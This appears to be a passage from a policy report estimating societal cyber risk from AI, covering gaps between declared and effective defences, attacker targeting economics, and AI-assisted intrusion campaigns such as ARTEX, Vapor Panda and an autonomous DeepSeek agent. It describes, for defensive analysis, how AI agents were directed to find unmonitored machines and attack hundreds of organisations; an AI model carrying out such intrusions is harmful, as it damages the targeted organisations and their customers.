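Simulated attacks could provide better evidence. In November 2026, the NCSC launched a scheme that gives public bodies and critical infrastructure operators access to approved companies that will attack their networks as a real adversary would (Shepherd, 2026, *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme*). Participants will probably want to keep their individual results confidential. But the NCSC could publish combined figures for each kind of organisation, such as how many noticed the intruder and how long that took, without telling attackers whom to target.

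## Do declared defences work when an intruder arrives?

An organisation can truthfully report a control that would not keep an intruder out. For example, in the median organisation in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), fewer than 1% of user accounts broke the rules on password complexity, but 4% used a password that had leaked in an earlier breach. An intruder who tries leaked passwords could get into those accounts even if the passwords meet the complexity rules.

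Surveys of declared controls therefore overstate how well organisations are defended. Evidence from incidents and live tests is too uneven for a precise correction, but it suggests that perhaps 40–70% of organisations that declare basic or hardened defences, and 25–60% of those that declare staffed defences, belong in the tier they declare.

### From having a control to stopping an intrusion

Suppose the control is EDR with a SOC watching it. It stops an intrusion only if the organisation has it, the intruder reaches a machine that runs it, the software raises an alert, and somebody responds in time. With invented figures for these four conditions, the share of intrusions stopped is

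60% × 80% × 50% × 50% = 12%

A survey would record that 60% of organisations have the control, which is five times the share of intrusions that it stops.

The chain is different for other defences. In the hardened tier nobody responds to alerts, so the chance that the software blocks the intruder by itself replaces the last two factors. For patching, the last factor is the chance that a fix exists before the attacker uses the flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers exploit a flaw, on average, about seven days before its patch is released, so there is often nothing to install when they strike.

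The product is exact if each factor counts only the cases that passed the earlier steps. In practice, an assessor has to take the factors from separate sources, each an average over many organisations. The product can then be inaccurate because the factors are correlated, as well-run organisations tend to do everything better. Suppose that 60 organisations in 100 have the control, and half of those 60 are well run.

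| Organisations with the control | Machines covered | Chance of an alert | Chance of a response in time | Intrusions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 well run | 95% | 75% | 80% | 57% |
| 30 badly run | 65% | 25% | 20% | 3% |
| Average | 80% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The three factors have the same averages as before, but the control now stops 60% × 30% = 18% of intrusions instead of 12%. With the strongest possible correlation, it would stop 30%.

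Correlation can also lower the result. A sensitive tool raises more alerts, and analysts who receive too many may miss the important one. In the extreme case, the organisations that get alerts never respond to them, and the control doesn't stop any intruders.

Intruders can choose where and when to act. A team that works from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays is on duty for 50 of the 168 hours in a week, or about 30% of the time. But in Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of the security company's own cases, attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. The team would have been at work for only about 12% of all the ransomware launches, though it might have noticed an earlier step in the attack during the day.

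### How long intruders go unnoticed

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days (the "dwell time"), up from 11 in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to reach its goal on AISI's Zero Energy network. Defenders who needed 14 days to notice such an attack would take more than 20 times as long as the attacker took to succeed.

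However, dwell time depends on the attacker's habits as well as the defender's skill. The median was 122 days both for spies, who try to stay hidden, and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. These workers use accounts their employer gave them, so most of the defences that define the tiers would not flag them. Ransomware groups eventually announce themselves because they want to be paid, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers. A short dwell time in such a case may mean only that the attackers worked quickly.

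Who noticed the intrusion first is a better guide to detection. Across all of Mandiant's investigations, victims found the first evidence 52% of the time, outsiders told them 34% of the time, and the attackers told them 14% of the time. In ransomware cases, victims found the first evidence 41% of the time. Some victims who noticed first will have done so only after the intruder had taken their data, so fewer than half may have had a real chance to stop the attack.

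Defenders also have less time to respond than they used to. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. According to Mandiant, the median delay before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A firm that reads its alerts each morning might once have evicted the first group before the second arrived.

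Even where every laptop runs EDR, coverage is also incomplete, because many routers, VPN devices and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) can't run it. Some intruders deliberately settle on these systems. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor often planted on such systems, lasted 393 days on average. Organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered the intruder, they had usually lost the record of how it got in. In the chain, the share of machines running EDR therefore overstates the chance that a skilled intruder encounters it.

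Sophos reports a much shorter median dwell time of three days, based on 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Of these cases, 84% come from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. About 69% involved customers of Sophos's managed detection service, a hired SOC, and had a median of two days. The rest came from its incident-response teams and had a median of five days.

Those three days may not all be the benefit of having a SOC, because the groups differ in other ways. Organisations that pay for monitoring may also patch faster, and a hired SOC opens cases that an unmonitored firm would never have noticed. Two days is still slow against some attackers. Across the cases, intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, which controls user accounts.

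Both companies earn money from the problem they describe. Mandiant sells investigations and security testing, and Sophos sells the monitoring that does well in its comparison. Their clients are also organisations that could pay for help or had already paid for it.

### Controls that victims lacked

In 59% of Sophos' cases, the victim had no second login factor or had not fully configured it. Some victims knew this, others had switched it on but set it up badly, and some wrongly believed it was on. A manager in either of the last two groups could honestly say in a survey that the firm requires a second factor.

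One of Sophos' customers had a second authentication factor, but attackers still got past it. They sent staff a link to a fake login page, passed each stolen password to the real site within seconds, and relied on the employee to approve the prompt that followed. The company was slow to reset the stolen passwords. When the attackers tried again nearly a week later, they didn't need a second factor because the earlier approval was still valid. The attack affected more than a fifth of the employees in some way before Sophos' team stopped it.

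Missing logs were the next most common problem. Many firewalls kept logs for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours, so a firm that truthfully said it kept logs could still be unable to trace an intruder who had arrived two weeks earlier. In 29% of cases, investigators found machines with no protection.

Verizon adds evidence on patching and configuration from scans of organisations' machines, which don't depend on a breach having occurred. In 2025, organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix was 43 days, about three times the Cyber Essentials limit. A complete fix covers every affected machine, so an organisation might patch 95% of its computers within a fortnight and take another month over the rest, any one of which may be enough for an intruder.

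Some of the configuration checks are strict, so a machine may fail one and still be hard to break into. Among more than 11 million desktops and servers, 97% failed a check on how many wrong passwords they allow before locking an account, and 90% failed one that requires passwords of at least 15 characters. A machine that requires 14 characters would fail the second check. Fewer than 10% failed a check on protection against one way of misusing other users' permissions. Most machines therefore match some parts of a secure configuration but not all of it.

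Verizon's maps of who has access to what are closer to a test of the whole network. In 16% of the organisations mapped, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of taking over an important administrator account or system. The calculation uses only permissions and leaves out the chance that a defender would notice. It therefore measures only how well the networks are hardened, and a security operations centre could still stop the intruder in some of them.

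### Attacks on live networks

Picus Security sells software that simulates attackers' actions on a customer's own network and records whether the customer's tools block each action, log it or raise an alert. ThreatCluster's *Picus Research Reveals Gaps in Post-Compromise Cyber Defense Effectiveness* (2026) reports that Picus's latest results cover more than 338 million simulations on working networks between January and June 2026.

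| Outcome of a simulated action | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 62% | 69% |
| Logged | 54% | 58% |
| Raised an alert | 14% | 14% |

The 2025 figures come from Picus Security (2025), which puts the share blocked in 2024 at 69%. The blocked share fell by seven points and recovered within two years.

The 69% figure combines very different situations. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (2026) reports that customers' tools blocked only 37% of actions after the simulated attacker had logged in. That figure is more relevant to AI tests such as AISI's, where the model starts inside the network. The tools blocked even fewer quiet actions, about 10%. SecurityBrief reports that they stopped just 1% of attempts to interfere with the record of typed commands, a common way to hide an attacker's activity.

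Defences often log an action without raising an alert. At most about a quarter of logged actions (14 of every 58) raised one. Logs of the rest would help an investigator afterwards but would not notify anyone at the time. Part of the reason is faults in the rules that turn logs into alerts. SecurityBrief attributes 49% of these faults to performance problems, up from 24% a year earlier.

The 14% is a rate per action, and a real intrusion consists of many actions. If each has an independent 14% chance of raising an alert, ten of them together have a chance of

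1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 78%

But the chances are unlikely to be independent. A broken rule on one machine is probably broken on all of them, and an intruder who avoids notice once may repeat the same method. The chance of at least one alert in ten actions is therefore between 14% and 78%, assuming that the intruder's actions resemble the simulated ones. An alert also has to reach a person who understands it, which these figures don't measure.

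Picus's customers pay to have their defences tested, so they are probably more careful than average, and a random sample of organisations would probably do worse. But a careful customer may run many simulations where it suspects a weakness, which would lower the scores. A few large customers could also account for much of the total. Picus benefits when the results look bad, because it sells a way to find and fix the gaps.

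### Why incident records can mislead

An attack gets into an incident database only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and the details reach the people who compile the data. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue describes these conditions and warns that the data leave out organisations that fended off their attackers. Ransomware appears in 48% of the breaches, for instance, but this doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering it.

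The filters can make better-defended organisations look worse. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Staffed | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful intrusions | 40 | 100 |
| Intrusions that the victim notices | 36 (90%) | 30 (30%) |
| Noticed intrusions that reach an incident responder | 18 (50%) | 3 (10%) |

The staffed organisations suffer fewer than half as many intrusions as the others, but six times as many of their intrusions appear in the responder's records, because they notice more of them and can afford to have them investigated.

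Verizon's breakdown by size may contain the same distortion. Of its 22,625 breaches, 7,153 hit organisations with up to 1,000 employees and 466 hit larger ones. The victim's size is unknown in the other two-thirds. Larger organisations make up about 6% of the cases where size is known. In the UK, medium and large businesses are about 3% of businesses with employees, and most of that 3% have fewer than 1,000 staff. The comparison is rough because Verizon's data cover 145 countries and include public bodies, but large organisations seem to be overrepresented among the breaches. Attackers may prefer them, or large organisations may notice and report more of their breaches.

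Detection matters less for ransomware, because the attackers reveal themselves. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees make up about 96% of the ransomware victims of known size in Verizon's data. Nearly all organisations are small, so this share doesn't show that small organisations resist attacks less well. Attackers also get into small organisations in much the same ways as they get into organisations overall. Exploited flaws began 26% of breaches at small organisations and 31% of all breaches, and stolen passwords began 13% of both.

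Missing controls are hard to interpret for a related reason. Sophos' 59% would mean a great deal if only 30% of comparable firms lacked a proper second factor. Firms without one would then turn up among the victims at more than three times the rate of the others:

(59 ÷ 30) ÷ (41 ÷ 70) = 3.4

If 59% of *all* comparable firms lacked a proper second factor, the ratio would be 1, and the data would give no sign that the control helps. Surveys can't settle the true share, because some firms wrongly believe they have the control.

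Differences in exposure also distort comparisons. A bank attracts more attempts than an accounting firm, so it spends more on security, and it may still suffer more intrusions. Someone who compared only spending and breaches would conclude that security spending leads to more breaches. A fair comparison needs organisations that face similar attackers and have similar internet-facing systems, including those that suffered no breach.

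Insurers could come closer to this, because they know which customers made no claim. But they often learn about a customer's controls from its application form, so they too are relying on declared defences. Simulations avoid the filters because the software records every attack, including the ones that fail. Picus' results therefore deserve more weight than incident records on whether a control works, even though its customers are unusual.

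### How far to mark down a declared tier

An assessor should correct for declared defences that don't work by moving some organisations to a lower tier, not by changing the tiers' attack success rates. If analysts on a staffed test network miss half of all intrusions, that tier's success rate already includes their mistakes. Raising it because real analysts also miss intrusions would count the same failure twice.

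| Declared tier | Share to leave in it | Tier for most of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40–70% | Unmonitored |
| Hardened | 40–70% | Basic |
| Staffed | 25–60% | Hardened |

These ranges are judgements. For the basic tier, the lower limit is based on the share of victims in Sophos' cases with a properly configured second factor (about 41%), and the upper limit on the share with no unprotected machines (about 71%). Victims are probably worse defended than other organisations, which favours the upper end, but the slow patching in Verizon's scans favours the lower end.

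The hardened tier has the same range because there is no good reason to trust organisations' declarations more at that level. It requires a secure configuration on top of everything in the basic tier, so there is more to get wrong, but the organisations that claim it probably have more expertise. Only 37% of actions after login were blocked, which is a reason not to leave many organisations in the hardened tier on the basis of a product list.

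The estimate for the staffed tier starts from the 52% of Mandiant's investigations in which the victim noticed the intrusion first. The true share could be higher, because an organisation that catches an intruder within minutes has little reason to hire Mandiant. It could also be much lower, because many victims notice too late and some never do. A team that stops work at 6 p.m. doesn't meet this tier's definition, though its employer may well report having a SOC.

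The size of the correction should depend on the evidence for each declaration. An organisation that has answered a test alert at 3 a.m. can stay in the staffed tier, and a system that passed an independent review needs little correction. A "yes" to a survey question about policy belongs near the lower end of the 40–70% range. Applying that range to the UK survey would reduce the share of large firms with basic defences or better from at most 70% to at most 28–49%, and the share of micro and small firms from about 23% to 9–16%.

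The same correction may suit firms of different sizes. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 34% of organisations with 100–250 employees stopped an attack before the criminals could encrypt data or extort money, compared with 46% of those with 3,001–5,000. The larger organisations were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to stop an attack, and in the UK survey large firms were also about 1.4 times as likely as medium ones to claim all five basic controls. The two surveys measure different things in different populations, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that declarations can still be used to rank groups of firms correctly.

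The correction can greatly change an estimate of harm. Suppose that 100 organisations declare staffed defences and an AI agent attacks each one once. The agent succeeds in 3% of attempts on organisations that are staffed and 40% (an invented figure) of attempts on those that are only hardened. If every declaration is accurate, the expected number of successes is 3. If only 60 of the organisations are staffed and the rest are hardened, it is about 18, and if only 25 are staffed, it is about 31.

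## Which organisations do attackers reach, and does AI change that?

Real attackers choose targets that are worth the effort, whereas the agent in the example above tried every organisation once. A tier's share of attacks can therefore be very different from its share of organisations. AI reduces the effort an attack takes, and in 2026 small groups used it to attack hundreds of organisations within days. There is much less evidence that AI has made attackers more successful against well-defended targets.

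### When is a target worth attacking?

A criminal who wants money gains from an attempt, on average, if

success probability × payoff > cost

The payoff is what the attacker earns, which may be much less than the victim loses. To earn it, the attacker has to spend time, get tools and risk arrest.

Suppose a region has 1,000 accounting firms and 10 banks like those in the first section. The success rates are the same as before, and the payoffs and costs are invented.

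| | Accounting firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 80% | 3% |
| Payoff | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average gain per attempt, before costs | $1,600 | $30,000 |
| Worth attacking at $5,000 per attempt? | No | Yes |
| Worth attacking at $200 per attempt? | Yes | Yes |

At $5,000 per attempt, the attacker targets only the banks, which are 1% of the organisations, and the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. If the cost falls to $200 and the attacker tries every organisation once, the firms receive 99% of the attacks. The expected number of successes then rises to about 800, even though the attacker's skill and the banks' security haven't changed.

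Cheaper attacks don't always put the firms at risk. An attacker who can manage only ten attempts a month will still choose the banks, because an attempt there earns $29,800 on average after costs, compared with $1,400 at a firm. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this limit "attacker scarcity". It argues that even a 50-person software company with poor defences has had little to fear from expert intruders, because they had more valuable targets. AI agents could remove that protection, since one operator can run many of them at once.

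Two older papers explain why so many badly defended people and firms escape harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Cormac Herley, 2010) separates attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach, such as spam, from attacks that take effort for each victim. The second type is profitable only against victims who are worth far more than average and whose value the attacker can see in advance. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Dinei Florêncio and Herley, 2011) adds that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing pets' names may get an attacker into a few bank accounts, but learning the names of a million people's pets would cost more than those accounts are worth.

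For the same reason, the accounting firms can escape attack even at $200 per attempt. If only one firm in ten holds anything worth $2,000 and the attacker can't tell which, the average gain falls from $1,600 to $160, below the cost of an attempt, so the attacker targets none of them.

AI may weaken this protection by raising the payoff. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could tailor an attack to each victim, for example by searching stolen files for what the victim would pay most to keep private. In one test, a model searched a large public collection of company emails without human help and found material that a blackmailer could use. The researchers thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely. But in the example, a model that doubled the average payoff from $200 to $400 would make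 the firms worth attacking again.

The computing cost of an attempt can already be low. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's Zero Energy network at a median cost of $168. In one real intrusion, described below, AI agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $140 at a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens and $1,400 at $1 per million. Some attackers pay nothing because they use stolen access. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon observed a campaign in which thieves stole access keys for AI models and used the models to search for more keys. These computing costs don't include the operator's time or risk of arrest.

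Spies follow a version of the same rule, but they want information. Even when an attempt takes little money or effort, a foreign intelligence service won't be interested in an ordinary accounting firm, though it might be if the firm has a defence contractor as a client.

### More attacks, or more successful ones?

AI might mainly increase attacks on weakly defended organisations, or it might bring well-defended ones within reach. Irregular expects both. It predicts that attackers will target small organisations they used to ignore, and that they will also test more of a large organisation's exposed systems and complete complex attacks more often. It bases this on tests of AI models, which can provide evidence of the models' skill but not of whom criminals will choose to attack.

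The number of victims doesn't show whether attackers are making more attempts or succeeding more often. Suppose successful intrusions at staffed organisations rise from 3 a year to 30. Attackers may have made 1,000 attempts instead of 100, with 3% succeeding as before, or they may still have made 100 attempts, with 30% succeeding. In the first case a SOC stops the same share of attempts as before, but in the second it has lost much of its value.

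Cheap attempts can also bring some well-defended targets within reach without any gain in skill. If each attempt on a bank has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%

At $200 each, the 20 attempts cost $4,000, less than a single attempt used to cost. The chance that at least one succeeds is probably much lower than it would be if the attempts were independent, because the defence that stopped the first may well stop the rest, and a SOC that has caught one intruder will watch for the next.

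Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two predictions.

| Evidence | If AI mainly multiplies attacks on weak targets | If AI brings well-defended targets within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per organisation | Rise most in the unmonitored and basic tiers | May hardly change |
| Success rate in the hardened and staffed tiers | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Share of victims in the hardened and staffed tiers | Falls | Rises, unless attacks on weak targets grow faster |
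| The same group's results at well-defended targets, before and after it adopts AI | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

The most useful measure is attackers' success rate within each defensive tier. A group's overall rate can mislead, because adding hundreds of speculative attempts will lower it even if the group has become more skilled. Companies that run security operations centres for many customers could supply the missing figures, since they see failed attempts and know each customer's defences.

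### Campaigns with known numbers of targets

Several recent campaigns used ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets AI models plan and carry out intrusions with ordinary hacking tools. Its developer released it in July 2026 and withdrew the code in October after attackers misused it, but copies still circulate. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the FBI warned in an alert of 13 November 2026 that ARTEX lets even small groups run several campaigns at once. The FBI did not publish the total number of organisations breached (Soha, *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, 2026), so any estimate of success must come from individual campaigns. The table includes two campaigns that used other tools.

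| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Reported successes | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | About 30 | "Several" | 10–17%, if "several" means three to five |
| Vapor Panda, using ARTEX, October 2026 | More than 200 | 9 confirmed, or about 140 including probable ones | About 4–70% |
| ConnectWise customers, using ARTEX, October 2026 | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7–50% |
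| South Korean gang, mostly using ARTEX | More than 90 | About 8.2 million stolen records | – |
| Lone attacker using DeepSeek, 2026 | 460 | Some | – |

None of these percentages is a tier success rate, because the targets' defences are unknown and probably varied within each campaign.

The American security company CrowdStrike tracks an espionage group that it calls Vapor Panda and links to China. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used ARTEX against organisations in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after entry at nine organisations, and saw attempts to guess passwords at at least 12 others. Other outlets put the number of victims at about 140. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains the difference by reporting that CrowdStrike told the news site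 CyberScoop it had either confirmed a compromise or found evidence of one, with moderate confidence, at roughly 70% of the targets.

The nine are therefore a minimum, and the 140 include organisations where an intrusion is likely but unproven. An assessor could use 140 as a rough upper estimate of initial access, but it would be a poor estimate of how often the group reached its goal, which CrowdStrike's figures don't measure.

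Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. Some of these organisations clearly had weaknesses, although they sound well defended. At one Greek government body, the attackers used authentication keys from 2022 that the body had probably never replaced. In one case, according to The Vanguard USA, the operator told the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor.

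CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers thinks AI has changed the speed and scale of attacks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports his view that Vapor Panda was already sophisticated and that AI let it attack hundreds of organisations at once. He also said that organisations with good visibility and round-the-clock monitoring can still detect such attacks. This favours the first prediction, but CrowdStrike sells that kind of monitoring, and Meyers gave no success rates for organisations that have it.

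The 2025 espionage case involved fewer targets, 30 in all, and they were more carefully chosen. Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government agencies, and that Anthropic said the AI did 80–90% of the work. Many such organisations have security teams, so the breaches are some evidence that AI-assisted attackers can get past a security team. They are weak evidence that AI made the breaches possible, because nobody knows how many of the targets the same hackers would have breached without it.

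The lone attacker's campaign shows more clearly what the AI contributed. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the Chinese-speaking attacker used the open-weight model DeepSeek against targets mainly in China and neighbouring countries. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the agent chose some of its own targets by weighing how severe a product's flaw was and how many people used the product. This is a crude version of the attacker's rule, with severity in place of the probability of success and popularity in place of the payoff.

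But finding targets was easier than breaking into them. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that the automated attacks initially stalled when targets required a login. Unit 42, the research team that investigated the campaign, attributes the campaign's confirmed impact to manual work. For this attacker, AI increased the number of targets much more than the chance of breaking into any one of them.

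In a February 2026 campaign that fits the same pattern, a low-skilled, Russian-speaking attacker compromised more than 600 firewalls (The CyberWire, 2026). The security company Arete, in *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices*, concludes that AI can make such an attacker more efficient but doesn't replace technical skill. The firewall count includes only successes, so it doesn't measure how often the attacker failed against better-defended networks.

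Criminal groups have also used ARTEX. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over ARTEX attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). A separate attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code against three large South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Criminals with a cheap tool therefore don't all choose small, weak targets. A bank's customer data may be valuable enough to justify many failed attempts.

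ConnectWise is an American software company whose customers had connected one of its services to their Microsoft 365 accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw attempts to sign in to the tenants (separate Microsoft 365 environments) of more than 2,250 customers, and attributed the attempts to another group that it links to China. Microsoft also said that most attempts failed, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026).

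The lower limit of 7% comes from the security company Huntress, which confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 tenants. The calculation assumes that all 162 are among Microsoft's 2,250. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that Huntress later found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants, and that more than 300 of these sign-ins succeeded. If the attackers made all the successful sign-ins, each to a different tenant, the lower limit would be about 13%.

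Some accounts of the FBI's alert say attackers accessed all 2,250 tenants, but the FBI statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) refers only to "attempted authentication". Counting every tenant as accessed would give a total nearly 14 times the number of confirmed victims.

These campaigns support the first prediction more strongly than the second, but they don't rule out the second, partly because the attackers may have been limited by their models. According to the FBI, attackers who use ARTEX mostly run it on DeepSeek's cheaper models. Attackers with an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra might succeed much more often against hardened targets than the groups in these campaigns did.

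### How a weak supplier exposes its customers

The ConnectWise attack reached many organisations through one supplier. ConnectWise sells mostly to managed service providers, the outside IT firms that run technology for small and medium-sized companies. Its Cloud Backup service copied those companies' emails and files, so each company had given it broad access to its Microsoft 365 tenant. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that a single stolen credential worked at every company that had granted this access. The attackers could sign in as the backup service, without any employee's password or second login factor.

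A customer's own defences did little to prevent this. The 162 tenants probably belonged to customers of Huntress, which monitors small and medium-sized businesses for signs of intrusion, so most of the victims probably had some monitoring. The attackers also tried 16 tenants in fields such as national security and trade policy. *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (iTnews, 2026) reports that those attempts failed mainly because the organisations didn't use ConnectWise. In both groups, whether an organisation used ConnectWise mattered more than its tier.

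The attack also deprived customers of some of their defences when they had most reason to look for an intruder. ConnectWise switched off Cloud Backup to contain the intrusion, so customers temporarily couldn't restore data from it. The company also suspended a connected service that provided security monitoring and alerts.

Attacks have spread through suppliers in this way before. In 2021, a ransomware gang compromised 60 direct customers of the software company Kaseya and, through them, around 1,500 businesses further down the chain, according to The Record. CrowdStrike describes access through a trusted cloud supplier as less closely monitored than more common ways in.

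Access to customers can make a small supplier far more valuable to an attacker. Suppose that one of the 1,000 accounting firms runs the payroll for a bank, and that an intruder who controls the firm has a 10% chance of reaching the bank's $1,000,000. The average gain from attacking the firm is then

0.80 × ($2,000 + 0.10 × $1,000,000) = $81,600

That is nearly three times the $30,000 from attacking the bank directly, enough to justify an attempt even at the old cost of $5,000. The FBI warns that ARTEX can map the links between organisations and use weaker vendors to reach more valuable networks. AI could therefore help attackers reach well-defended organisations by finding weak suppliers, even if it never gets better at beating a SOC.

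If the attacker tries both routes and their outcomes are independent, the bank's chance of a compromise rises from 3% to

1 − (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.80 × 0.10) = 11%

An assessor who knew only the bank's tier would underestimate its risk by more than a factor of three.

Shared suppliers also make simultaneous breaches much more likely. If 100 banks each have an independent 3% chance of being compromised, the expected number of victims is 3, and the chance of 10 or more is less than one in a thousand. Now suppose the banks can be compromised only through one shared supplier, which has a 3% chance of being breached, and that a breach there compromises all of them. The expected number of victims is still 3, but there is a 3% chance that all 100 banks are compromised together.

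## How can results for each tier be combined into an estimate of societal risk?

An assessor can estimate the losses in each defender tier and add them up:

expected yearly loss = the sum over tiers of (organisations × attempts per organisation × tier success rate × loss per success)

The number of attempts is the yearly average for an organisation in the tier, and the loss is the average over all successful attempts. The risk due to an AI model is this sum when attackers have the model minus the sum when they don't.

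### A worked example

The table applies the formula to an imaginary country of one million organisations, where attackers have the model. All the inputs are hypothetical. Surveys give only wide ranges for the number of organisations in each tier, and good data on the other inputs are even rarer. The number of attempts differs between tiers because attackers prefer targets that are worth the effort.

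| Tier | Organisations | Attempts each | Success rate | Loss per success | Successes | Yearly loss | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 700,000 | 0.05 | 60% | £10,000 | 21,000 | £0.21bn | 1.3% |
| Basic | 200,000 | 0.1 | 30% | £100,000 | 6,000 | £0.6bn | 3.7% |
| Hardened | 90,000 | 0.3 | 10% | £2m | 2,700 | £5.4bn | 33% |
| Staffed | 10,000 | 2 | 1% | £50m | 200 | £10bn | 62% |
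| Total | 1,000,000 | – | – | – | 29,900 | £16.2bn | 100% |

Unmonitored organisations suffer 70% of the successful attacks but only 1.3% of the losses. The staffed tier has by far the lowest success rate but accounts for most of the losses, because each of its organisations faces 40 times as many attempts as an unmonitored one and loses 5,000 times as much per successful attack.

The total therefore depends heavily on the staffed tier's success rate. Each percentage point adds £10bn, so a range of 0 to 10% gives a total of anywhere from £6.2bn to £106.2bn. Varying the unmonitored tier's success rate from 0 to 100% changes the total by only £0.35bn. Existing tests cover the unmonitored tier best and the staffed tier worst, even though the staffed tier's success rate affects the total most with inputs like these.

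To estimate the risk the model adds, the assessor also needs figures for a world without it. Suppose that without the model, attackers make fewer attempts in every tier and have a lower success rate in all but the weakest tier.

| Tier | Attempts each, without | Success rate, without | Loss without | Loss with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 0.01 | 60% | £0.04bn | £0.21bn | £0.17bn |
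| Basic | 0.05 | 20% | £0.2bn | £0.6bn | £0.4bn |
| Hardened | 0.2 | 5% | £1.8bn | £5.4bn | £3.6bn |
| Staffed | 1.6 | 0.8% | £6.4bn | £10bn | £3.6bn |
| Total | – | – | £8.4bn | £16.2bn | £7.8bn |

The model adds £7.8bn a year in losses, roughly doubling them, and quadruples the number of successful attacks from about 7,200 to 29,900. The hardened and staffed tiers contribute equally to the increase in losses, although the staffed tier has much larger losses than the hardened tier both with and without the model.

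"Without the model" also needs a definition. If attackers could cause £15bn of losses with a rival model that anyone can download, the new model adds only £1.2bn. A comparison with a world that has no AI measures the effect of AI in general rather than the effect of the new model.

Tier averages can mislead when an assessor moves organisations between tiers. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 staffed organisations turn out to have no night shift and belong in the hardened tier. They are still large, so each still faces two attempts a year and loses £50m per success, but attackers now succeed 10% of the time, and the country's total rises to £52.2bn. If the assessor instead gave them the hardened tier's averages (0.3 attempts and £2m), the total would fall to £12.5bn, even though defences had proved worse than expected. Splitting each tier by size of organisation avoids this mistake.

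### Three averages from the same figures

The four success rates in the first table have a different average under each weighting.

| Weighting | Average success rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| By organisations | 49% | The chance of success against an organisation picked at random |
| By attempts | 29% | The share of the year's attempts that succeed |
| By losses | 1.5% | The share of the money at stake that victims lose |

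The last row weights each tier by what it would lose if every attempt succeeded. Those losses would come to £1,056bn for the whole country, nearly all of them in the staffed tier. The £16.2bn total is 1.5% of that amount.

All three averages are correct, but new evidence changes them by very different amounts. Suppose a better model raises the success rate in the staffed tier from 1% to 2%. The average weighted by organisations hardly changes, and the average weighted by attempts rises by 0.2 percentage points. The average weighted by losses rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, and the country loses another £10bn a year. Someone who tracked only the share of organisations that a model could break into would miss the change.

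The definition of an attempt has to stay the same throughout the calculation. Suppose criminals email 1,000 firms, someone clicks the link at 50 of them, and five of those firms are compromised. This counts as either 1,000 attempts with a 0.5% success rate or 50 attempts with a 10% success rate. An assessor who multiplied 1,000 attempts from one source by a 10% success rate from another would expect 100 victims instead of five.

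### What a laboratory result contributes

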